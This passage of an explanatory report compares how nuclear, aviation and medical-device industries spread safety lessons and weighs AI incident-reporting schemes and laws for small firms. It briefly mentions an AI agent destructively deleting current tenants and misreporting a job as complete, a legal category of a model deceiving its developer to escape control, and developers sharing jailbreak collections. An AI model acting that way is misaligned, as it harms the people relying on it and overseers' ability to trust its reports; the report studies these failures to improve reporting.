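| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Weaknesses in the most advanced models, attacks on them and dangerous capabilities |
| Gold Eagle | AI companies, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure | Software vulnerabilities |
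| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone may report, but only a trusted group receives the reports | AI incidents |
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Not settled as of February 2026 | Threats to the security of AI |

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the agreement's scope "deliberately narrow". Members may use what they learn only for nine purposes, such as testing models and improving safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member firms but doesn't describe any.

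A small firm could benefit from these improvements without knowing it. But the mail-order company's accident would probably fall outside the agreement, because nobody had attacked the model and the harm was small by the Forum's standards. The Forum plans to invite other developers of advanced AI to join. It hasn't announced similar plans for deployers, who know the most about such accidents.

The Forum also argues that near misses and minor incidents are better shared voluntarily than through compulsory reporting, because broad rules would give regulators too many reports to handle and discourage companies from speaking openly. Its members would have to obey those rules, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still reasonable, but it assumes that the firms that have near misses also have a voluntary exchange where they can report them, and the bookkeeper who catches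 an £18,000 invoice has none.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened its incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. It removes identifying details from reports and passes them to a trusted group. At launch, MITRE said it would consider organisations that submitted incidents for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute. A small heating company could qualify in principle, but it would need to have heard of MITRE and worked out what its AI agent had done.

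The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC to cover a technology rather than an industry. By then the government had a draft memo but no timeline. Nick Andersen, the official in charge, said he wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't feel they needed to build a parallel group later. IT-ISAC, the IT industry's existing centre, would rather not have a new one, as it makes clear in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has its own position to protect, but a new centre would also mean another set of alerts for firms that belong to several.

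The government moved faster with Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026, six weeks after President Trump ordered it. The Treasury runs it, and a new platform collects reports of vulnerabilities AI has found, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. In the simplest case, an AI company's model finds a software flaw, the software's maker writes a fix, and a power company installs it before attackers learn of the flaw.

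Gold Eagle therefore uses AI to find faults in ordinary software, and isn't designed to collect lessons about AI agents that went wrong. Small firms may not learn much about software from it, either. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the government hasn't explained who will have access to the findings, how long participants will keep them private, or whether software companies may warn their customers. A letting agency could still receive the repair in a routine update, as it does with other fixes that vendors make quietly.

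These exchanges also depend on government support, which changes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents in January 2025. By November 2026, CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The law that protects companies when they share signs of cyberattacks is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). That law covers attacks and defences, so it probably wouldn't help a company that wanted to tell others about an AI agent's mistake when no attack was involved.

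### Carrying the guidance further

Trade associations and public advice services can bring guidance to firms that would never join an exchange, and they pass on news quickly. *White House announces cybersecurity clearinghouse for software patches* (2026), a one-minute read in the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal, told readers about Gold Eagle the day after the announcement. The Rural Health Information Hub (2026) also reported the order behind it to rural clinics and hospitals. These notices alert readers to news but don't tell a clinic how to set up an agent.

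The order calls on officials to make AI security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Small organisations are included if they count as critical infrastructure, which a heating company generally doesn't.

Public advisers can pass on know-how because they work with one firm at a time. In the United States, Small Business Development Centers advise owners for free, and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership helps small manufacturers through centres in every state. NIST, which oversees the partnership, counted roughly 30,000 manufacturers a year dealing with the partnership in the early 2020s, or about one in eight US manufacturing firms. Few other channels reach as large a share of an industry's small firms.

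There is some evidence that this kind of help works. Ronald Jarmin's *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth* (1999) compared plants that used such services with others between 1987 and 1992, and found that labour productivity grew between 3.4% and 16% more at the plants that used them. The plants chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may be because better managers are more willing to ask for help. The study also predates AI agents by decades, and an adviser who knows machine tools may know no more about an agent's permissions than the owner does.

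A trade association could prepare its members more cheaply than a consultant could. Suppose an association of 5,000 letting agencies pays someone £6,000 to list where to find the deletion setting in each of the five property programs its members use most. This would cost £1.20 per member, compared with £800 for a consultant's day. Members could also report problems they had encountered. The association would have to update the list whenever one of the five vendors changed its menus, and agencies that don't pay for membership might never see it.

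## Which institutions have spread safety lessons in other industries?

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A gauge seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing what had escaped. Luckily, the plant was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences.

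An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after the memo, the same kind of valve stuck open in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators cut the flow of emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core suffered severe damage.

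The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. The Commission estimated that there would be 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people within 50 miles, but that the accident would cost $1 billion or more.

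The engineer's memo was one of several missed warnings. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, these valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. In April 1978 the company received a report of the same danger from an engineer at another utility, but it took nine months to reply and didn't pass the concern on. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, had also pointed out the danger in January 1978, but the NRC didn't notify the plants either. People in three organisations therefore understood the problem about a year or more before the accident, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not.

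Staff at Three Mile Island might have missed a warning even if someone had sent one. The technical analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right people, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

The plant had also drawn an incomplete lesson from its own experience. The valve had stuck open a year before the accident, and the plant responded by adding an indicator light to the control room. The light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators relied on that light during the accident. An owner who relies on an AI agent's message that a job is complete could make the same mistake.

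### How the nuclear industry followed up its warnings

The Commission recommended that the industry collect and analyse experience from all plants and pass it quickly to whoever needed it. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident, and in 1981 it took charge of a network to do this. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) explains how the network handled an event.

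The plant first had to report the event to the NRC, within 24 hours for the most urgent fifth of cases and within 30 days for the rest. It sent INPO a copy at the same time. Plants filed about 4,900 of these reports in 1981. If each took half an hour to assess, a utility would have needed more than one full-time employee to read them all. The NRC endorsed INPO's network partly because it spared each plant from setting up a large staff for this work.

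An experienced reviewer at INPO classified each event as significant, possibly significant or not significant, and a second reviewer checked those the first had rejected. The reviewers looked for events that could have been worse under other conditions, and for mistakes that came from misunderstanding how the plant behaves. Davis-Besse would have met both criteria, but INPO wrote them after Three Mile Island, presumably with that accident in mind.

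INPO quickly sent all utilities a short notice of each significant event over a computer network. Its staff then studied the event in more detail, usually with help from the plant and its suppliers. They expected to do this for 3–4% of events, or roughly 150 to 200 a year. If other plants needed to act, INPO sent them a concise report with recommendations. The report was coloured red, yellow or green to show how urgently the plants should review it.

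Each utility decided how to apply the recommendations to its own plants, and INPO's evaluators asked what it had done when they next visited. INPO went further than the sharing centres in banking, which leave it to members to act on an alert. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) now works in a similar way across countries. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains that members are expected to carry out the reports' recommendations, and that visiting teams from other plants judge whether the changes have worked.

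James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed several reasons for utilities to take these visits seriously in a talk (Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and discusses it with the utility's chief executive. The grades are confidential, but chief executives put pressure on colleagues whose plants do badly, and the results can affect what a utility pays for insurance. Membership was compulsory from the start, and by 2015 all 26 US nuclear utilities belonged.

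Ellis credits this system with large improvements in safety and reliability, but he ran it, so he is hardly neutral. It was also not the only change after the accident. According to NRC's *Task I.E*, the regulator began requiring every plant to have procedures for learning from experience elsewhere, and it planned its own office to analyse such experience. INPO's effect is hard to separate from the effects of these changes because there is no comparison case showing how the American nuclear industry would have performed over those thirty years without it.

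The requirement also told plants to make sure that staff did not routinely receive so much unimportant information that it hid the important parts, a problem that designers of warning systems can easily forget. The letting agency's manager would benefit from a similar rule if she joined a centre that sends 20 alerts a day.

### The same lesson twice at BP

The oil company BP shows what can happen when nobody checks that a company acts on a lesson. Within two weeks in 2000, its complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam pipe and a fire. BP's chief executive told staff that BP would learn from them. In 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. American investigators found that BP had not reviewed its refineries worldwide to make the changes identified after Grangemouth. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil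 spill recounts this history in *Changing Business as Usual*.

BP had money, experts and knowledge of what had gone wrong, and the lesson only had to pass from one part of the company to another. But it tracked safety mostly by counting injuries to individual workers, such as slips and sprains. Those injuries fell by about 75% in the decade after 1999. A low injury count is little help in predicting whether a refinery will explode, so the company could believe it was getting safer while its most dangerous equipment got worse.

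Contractors don't necessarily carry lessons between customers, either. Halliburton cemented a well off Australia that blew out in August 2009 after the cement seal failed. The official inquiry did not criticise Halliburton, because the well's operator was in charge and had expected it only to follow instructions. Eight months after that blowout, the well under the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Halliburton had cemented that well too, with a mixture that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. An AI vendor that sees a customer set up an agent dangerously could also defer to the customer as the one in charge.

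### How a pilot's mistake becomes a warning

Aviation has separate institutions for accidents and for mistakes that did no harm.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline and the aircraft's maker. The board publishes what it thinks caused the accident and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The FAA must respond to recommendations addressed to it but can reject them.

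The law also partly addresses the legal risk that leads companies to avoid written reports after a data breach. People suing over a crash can't use the board's conclusions about its cause as evidence, although they can use many of the facts that investigators collected. The board can therefore write plainly about the cause without giving either side a ready-made argument in court.

But an investigation starts only after something has gone badly wrong. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline, United, had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

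The FAA set up a scheme for reporting such near misses the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme.

Suppose a pilot hears an instruction meant for a flight with a similar call sign and descends 500 feet too far, with no other aircraft nearby. Within ten days, she sends NASA a report explaining what happened and why she thinks it did. Analysts with experience as pilots or air traffic controllers read it, and one may phone her for details. NASA then removes her name and returns the part of the form that identifies her, stamped to prove that she filed it. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA can also add the anonymous version to a public database, and it publishes the best examples in a free monthly newsletter, where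 a pilot at another airline might read about the two call signs.

The stamped slip gives her a reason to report. The FAA may still learn about her descent from radar and record a violation, but it generally won't fine her or suspend her licence if she made an honest mistake and has had no recorded violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate rule-breaking.

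The reports pilots send to NASA can't show how often each mistake happens, because reporting is voluntary and pilots are probably more likely to report when they fear a penalty. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had also led to missing incidents, and to data that analysts couldn't compare. They were more impressed with transport, where investigators look for root causes and others use the findings to design safety measures.

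Outside bodies such as regulators and investigators seem to help airlines learn. Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is an Island*, studied large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011. They found that the strength and activity of the bodies monitoring an airline influenced how fast it learned from failures, and concluded that these outside forces were a major driver of improvement. However, countries with strong regulators may also have had newer aircraft, better airports and more experienced pilots, and it is hard to be sure that a comparison has allowed for all of these differences.

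The airlines in that study were large. Private pilots in the United States can send reports to NASA, get the same protection and read the same newsletter, yet private flying has roughly one fatal accident for every 100,000 flight hours, many times the airlines' rate. Much of the gap exists because an airliner has two professional pilots, better equipment and a company that checks their training, while a private pilot may fly alone at weekends in an old aircraft. But the gap also suggests that good, free warnings won't make the smallest operators as safe as the largest.

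### Six million hidden reports

Medical devices offer something closer to an experiment, because some failure reports were public and others were hidden. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days, and the FDA puts the reports in a public database. From 1999, the FDA let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead, to reduce paperwork, and it didn't publish them. A former deputy commissioner of the FDA didn't know the programme existed, and sales representatives could leave out the hidden events when describing how safe a device was.

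A journalist exposed the programme in March 2019. In June the FDA closed it and released 6 million hidden reports, covering 102 types of device such as surgical staplers and dental implants. The public database contained 9 million reports over the same period.

Manufacturers suddenly knew far more about their competitors' failures, whether or not the competitors liked it. Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, used the release to find out how they responded. They compared applications to sell new devices in the exposed markets, those with at least one hidden report, with applications in other markets, from 2003 to 2023. This method is called difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose yearly applications fell from 100 to 90 in the exposed markets and rose from 100 to 111 in the others. Without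 the release, the exposed markets would presumably have reached 111 as well, so the estimated effect is

90 / 111 − 1 ≈ −19%

In the actual data, Cunningham and Kao worked with the logarithm of the number of applications and estimated an effect of −0.207. This corresponds to

*e*^(−0.207) − 1 ≈ −19%

The percentage is approximate. In most years, most markets had no applications, and zero has no logarithm, so Cunningham and Kao must have adjusted the counts, perhaps by adding one to each. They got similar results when they left out devices connected with Covid-19, which arrived a few months after the release.

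The fall could have happened because manufacturers could no longer hide their own bad news, or because they could now read everyone else's. The timing helps separate these explanations, because the FDA started closing the programme to some manufacturers in 2017 but kept the old reports secret until 2019. Applications in exposed markets fell by about 3% after 2017, which could easily be chance, and by about a further 17% after the reports were released. Individual firms also cut back after 2019 in markets where the newly public reports were about other companies' devices. Cunningham and Kao conclude that firms were mainly reacting to what they learned about their rivals' products.

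That is probably right, but the release also brought bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, which could have deterred firms from the same markets. Cunningham and Kao argue that a general loss of reputation doesn't explain the effect, because companies that had sold devices in the exposed markets cut back there and in closely related markets, with no clear cutback elsewhere. But one type of device could still have lost its reputation, and a company could reasonably avoid surgical staplers because they had been in the news.

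Companies new to the affected markets responded differently. Their new devices were more likely to build on technology that nobody had built on before, and more of their patents concerned safety. This fits the idea that they studied the failures and designed around them. But fewer companies entered those markets, so the better devices came from a smaller group.

"Safer" here refers to patents, and Cunningham and Kao did not measure whether the new devices injured fewer patients. It is also unclear whether the 19% fall was good for patients, because it may have included useful devices that manufacturers had become too nervous to develop, as well as dangerous ones.

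UCLA Anderson Review's summary for general readers, *How Medical Device Makers Reacted to Publication of a Once-Secret Database*, reports that the quality and safety of new devices "got better" but leaves out how the researchers measured safety. It also says that the hidden reports made up about two-thirds of the total, but 6 million out of 15 million is 40%.

Still, this is some of the best evidence that companies act on other companies' failures when they can see them. The companies in the study were device manufacturers with research departments and strong reasons to study their competitors. The closest equivalent in AI would be Lovable or Cursor reading a complete record of Replit's failures. The study doesn't cover the hospitals that bought the devices, and they would be the equivalent of the heating company.

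Reports can be hard to interpret even when there are millions of them. A nurse who reports that a pump "failed" may have found a broken part or pressed the wrong button. *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events* (Maslach, Branzei and colleagues, 2018) examines how device makers learn from reports like these, including, as its title suggests, from the noise in them. If forty nurses report a broken pump and all forty pumps work perfectly, the manufacturer could close the cases as user error, or it could ask why forty trained people pressed the wrong button. An AI vendor will get many similar complaints from owners who can't tell a faulty agent from a badly written instruction, and it would be a mistake to throw them away.

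### Who reports, and who checks?

| Institution | Who must report | Who gets protection | Who analyses | Who receives the lesson | Who checks for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear plants, under the regulator's rules | Plants, because their grades stay confidential | INPO, with the plant and its suppliers | All nuclear utilities | INPO's visiting evaluators |
| US air accident investigation | Aircraft operators | Anyone sued over the crash, since courts can't use the board's conclusions | An independent board | Anyone | The board follows up, but only the regulator can order changes |
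| NASA's reporting system | Nobody | The person who reports, within limits | NASA's analysts | The regulator and anyone who reads the database | Nobody routinely |
| US medical device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | Until 2019, some manufacturers, through secrecy | The regulator and outside researchers | Anyone | The regulator, mainly for a company's own devices |

AI has parts of these arrangements. The Agent Incident Registry analyses events, and MITRE's scheme keeps those who report incidents anonymous. But neither sends anyone to check whether a firm has changed its permissions. Even if Babcock & Wilcox had sent a warning to Three Mile Island, it would probably have failed at this step.

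The FDA protected companies by hiding what they reported, so other companies learned nothing from it. NASA publishes the mistake but hides who made it, which might also satisfy a company that fears embarrassment over an AI failure. But removing a name may not be enough when the details are unusual. Anyone in the industry would recognise a bank from a report that it cut 45 jobs after installing a voice bot.

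### Is AI too different?

Ellis subtitled his talk on INPO "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" Nuclear utilities mostly serve different regions, so they compete less than most companies. They use essentially identical technology and have few secrets to protect from each other. They had also all been through the same frightening accident. Ellis notes that medicine, refining and oil exploration have looked into copying INPO.

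AI seems even less promising, because too many firms use it for anyone to inspect them the way INPO inspects power plants. The United States had 72 working reactors when the Commission reported. More than a million American firms now use AI, if the Census rates apply to the country's roughly six million employers. Even a one-hour phone call to each of a million firms would occupy about 600 people for a year, and many owners wouldn't answer.

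A thousand heating companies that rent the same agent have more uniform technology than the nuclear industry ever had. A body like INPO could visit the vendors instead of their customers. The AI Agent Index covered 30 prominent agents, which is close to the number of utilities in INPO. An evaluator could ask each vendor whether its agent can delete records in bulk without approval, then return a year later to see if the answer had changed. This would miss faults in a customer's own setup, and it would require rival vendors to tell the evaluator about their failures. Competition need not prevent that, since airlines compete fiercely and still take part in accident investigations, but airlines are required to take part.

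AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. An AI vendor might replace its model several times in thirteen months, the time between the engineer's memo and Three Mile Island. This is a good reason to send short notices first, as INPO does, and to save detailed studies for lessons that outlast a model, such as those about permissions. Fixes can also be faster, since a vendor can change a default setting for all its customers in an afternoon, while a utility may have to shut down a reactor to replace a valve.

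The lack of a licence is harder to get around. A nuclear plant can't run without the government's permission, and a pilot can't fly without a licence. The owner of the heating company needs no licence for her agent, so she has no penalty to avoid and a stamped slip is no use to her. Vendors don't need one either, at least not for an ordinary booking agent.

Fear for the whole industry could also motivate companies to share safety lessons. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the Deepwater Horizon commission's view that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, depend on its "lowest-performing members". Nuclear utilities believed this after Three Mile Island, because another accident at any plant could have closed them all. AI vendors have less reason to worry that failures at small firms will hurt the whole industry. If one vendor's agent double-books a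 heating company's engineers, customers may switch to a rival, which then gains from the failure. INPO and NASA's system were both created after widely known disasters, but even a hundred thousand small mistakes in calendars and customer lists might never draw that much attention.

Small firms might report failures for a different reason: to find out what went wrong. A pilot who descends too far usually knows it and can often say why, but the owner of the heating company knows only that three engineers turned up at the same house. If she could send the agent's records to an analyst and get back an explanation and a setting to change, she would have a reason to report even without a penalty to escape. The analyst would also learn about the kind of failure that rarely reaches a newspaper or an incident database. This would require someone to pay for the analyst, and the records would have to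 still exist.

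## What would current laws and proposals change?

A law could require companies to report AI failures to someone able to analyse them. The EU, California and New York have each passed such a law, but all three laws deal with serious harm, and late adopters are more likely to have ordinary accidents.

Suppose the letting agency's manager asks her AI agent to remove former tenants from the tenant list. The agent deletes everyone whose fixed-term lease has expired, including 240 people who still live in their homes under rolling contracts. The last backup is two months old, so her staff spend a week rebuilding the list from bank statements and emails. Would anyone have to report this, and would another letting agency ever hear of it?

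### Three laws and 240 tenants

If the agency were in Dublin, the relevant law would be Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the vendors, to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

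The deletion would almost certainly not qualify. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not keeping a list of tenants. Even if that were a high-risk use, the vendor could argue that a week of lost work isn't serious harm to property.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, has also delayed the high-risk rules. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare for duties due in those years. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it can have little effect before then, whatever its formal start date.

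Some of the reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Article 73 doesn't require the office or national authorities to publish the reports they receive.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models, so the company that makes the letting agency's software would have no duties under it. Those developers must report four kinds of event. Three involve death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent wrongly telling a letting agency that its list is in order would not fall into any of these categories.

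New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later replaced this with California's definition, so the New York law doesn't cover the deletion either.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Report due for the 240 tenants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities or the AI Office | Almost certainly not |
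| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | The state | No |

The GDPR, the EU's older data protection regulation, comes closer because it treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach. A firm must tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk, and Britain has kept this rule. The manager might therefore have to report the deletion herself. But the regulator would mainly want to know whether she had protected her tenants' data, and it wouldn't normally send her account to other letting agencies.

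It is reasonable for these laws to concentrate on grave cases, but this leaves the most common accidents to voluntary schemes.

### A voluntary route in Congress

One such scheme is before the US Congress. Deborah Ross and two other House members introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June. Ross's revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would direct the standards agency NIST to run a programme for voluntary reports of AI "flaws", including a national database.

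The bill defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows an AI system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy can be implicit, and the flaw is "not dependent on the presence of malicious intent or related harm". Under this broad definition, software that lets a letting agency's AI agent delete current tenants' records has a flaw, even if somebody catches the mistake in time, because no agency wants its agent to do that.

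NIST would also bring companies, academics and others together to agree on definitions of nine terms, including "accidents", "hazards", "misuse" and "incidents". This would be useful because Sidhu and colleagues found that existing definitions conflict.

NIST would do less about incidents than about flaws. It would only ask experts to consider a voluntary process for reporting incidents and to assess whether tracking them was worth the cost. The manager could report that her software allows bulk deletion without approval, but she might have nowhere to report the incident involving the 240 tenants, which is the part another letting agency would recognise.

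The bill doesn't settle how much of the database the public could see. The database is modeled on NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which anyone can search. The announcement from Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, refers to fixing flaws "before they can be exploited", so the sponsors seem to have been thinking more about attackers than accidents.

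The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). No vote appears to have followed. If the bill becomes law, NIST will have three years to report to Congress on the results. Roll Call also describes a separate draft from two House members that would override many state AI laws, which could affect the California and New York rules.

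### Who should report, and about what?

Researchers disagree about where a reporting system should start. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), want a hybrid system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily. Members of the public could also submit reports. All reports would follow one standard format, and an independent agency would investigate significant cases. The letting agency's manager could report her case voluntarily, but it is probably too small to be investigated, and she can't explain the failure without an investigator.

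McGregor advises governments to collect only security incidents at first. Governments have decades of experience cataloguing software weaknesses, and most people accept that these catalogues serve companies as well as the public. Data on harm is more contentious because it can help people sue powerful companies. He points out that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission still has to defend its authority to publish product hazards. Governments could add other incidents once they had the staff and experience.

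He is probably right about the politics, and he supports H.R. 9333 partly because it starts with definitions and voluntary reports. But no attacker deleted the 240 tenants' records, so the letting agency's case would have to wait for the later stage.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting in nine American industries, including dams, railways and pesticides. They leave out security incidents, the very ones McGregor would start with. Instead of one design, they set out seven choices:

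- whether the purpose is to learn or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- which type of incident counts
- whether near misses and hazards count as well as harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

The choice of purpose affects most of the other choices, because companies, like pilots, are reluctant to report their own failures to an agency that can punish them. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, and they suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems.

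They also favour collecting reports from several kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff often added details about a collision that someone else had already reported.

Knowledge of the deletion is similarly split among three parties. The manager knows which tenants still live in their homes, the software company has the record of what the agent did, and the model's developer may know that the same misunderstanding has happened elsewhere. The manager couldn't use a form written for the developer's engineers, so each party would need a form suited to what it knows.

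### Publish the failure, protect the reporter?

Two other American bills from the summer of 2026 take different approaches to secrecy. In the House, Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make developers of designated models report dangerous behaviour and capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. In return, the reports would be exempt from public disclosure. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit against the developer, and no government could use it to regulate or punish the developer. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the bill as referred to a House committee on 25 June.

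Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would set up a public database to which companies, researchers and civil society groups could report cases in confidence. NIST would identify the causes, including how the firm had deployed and operated the system, and publish anonymised accounts of selected cases. It would give priority to cases involving critical infrastructure, severe harm or widely used systems, so it might include the deletion if many people used the agent.

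The main argument for publication is that other firms can't learn from reports they never see, such as the hidden ones on medical devices. Moran's bill would give developers a strong reason to be frank with the government, but other firms would learn nothing directly.

Publishing a weakness before the vendor has fixed it can help attackers, which is a good reason for delay in a case like EchoLeak. But an attacker gains very little from knowing that an agent misunderstood a lease, so this concern gives little reason to delay publishing the case of the 240 tenants.

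Confidentiality and legal protection would encourage reports, as they do in NASA's scheme for pilots. But people who were harmed may need those reports as evidence. Moran's bill tries to preserve their rights by protecting only the report and material prepared solely for it, so they could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. That may be little help to a small firm whose vendor holds all the logs. The letting agency could be on either side of such a case, sued by its tenants or suing its software supplier.

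A sensible compromise is to name the product but keep the reporter anonymous. Another letting agency could then check whether it uses the same software without needing to know who lost the records. Warner's bill requires NIST to anonymise "those affected" but doesn't specify whether that includes the vendor. It also requires NIST to consult the developer or provider before publishing a safety incident. Consultation could correct mistakes, but it would also give the company a chance to argue for a vaguer account.

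### What an investigator would need

A published report is of little use if nobody knows why the agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends what to put in a report and what to keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for an investigator | What it could reveal about the 240 tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Extracts without private details | The full instructions, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, with times | The agent took an expired lease to mean that the tenant had left |
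| System documentation | The exact model and system version, with links to public documents | A record of changes to the model and surrounding software | An update the week before had removed an approval step |
| Tool information | Which tools the agent used and what they allowed | Each action, how the agent got access, and the state of the data before and after | The agent could delete records in bulk |

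The details in the last column are invented, but they show how one accident can have several causes. Ezell and colleagues separate faults in the system, the conditions it was working in, and errors in how the agent handled the task. Here the missing approval step was a system fault, the vague request and excessive permission were conditions, and misreading the leases was an error of understanding. A report that blamed "the AI" would help neither the manager, who can remove the permission this afternoon, nor the vendor, who alone can restore the approval step.

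Logs have limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what produced its actions. The logs may also have been deleted or never stored. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If the manager first noticed the missing tenants when the quarterly statements went out, the logs might already have been deleted by the time an investigator looked for them.

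Sidhu and colleagues offer a form that people can fill in gradually. An initial report gets a number, and later reports add what has come to light since. For dates and some measures of harm, the reporter marks whether the answer is known, estimated or unknown. The manager's first report might contain these entries:

| Part of the form | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Type of report and her role | Initial; deployer |
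| Start and detection dates | 3 March (estimated); 9 March (known) |
| What the system did | Deleted 240 current tenants when asked to remove former ones |
| Model name and version | Doesn't know |
| Intended use | Other: keeping tenant records |
| Set-up | Could edit and delete without approval |
| Harm | Financial: about 200 hours of staff time (estimated) |
| Suspected factors | User behaviour; deployment context |

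The form puts the description of what happened before the questions about causes, so someone can file a useful report without understanding the failure. But it was clearly written with developers in mind. It requires the model's name and version, with no "unknown" box, though a customer may have no way to find them out. Its list of uses leaves out ordinary office work. Most importantly for late adopters, the form has no field for what another firm should do differently, so someone has to turn the report into advice.

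### A notice for the next letting agency

The advice for another letting agency could fit on one page:

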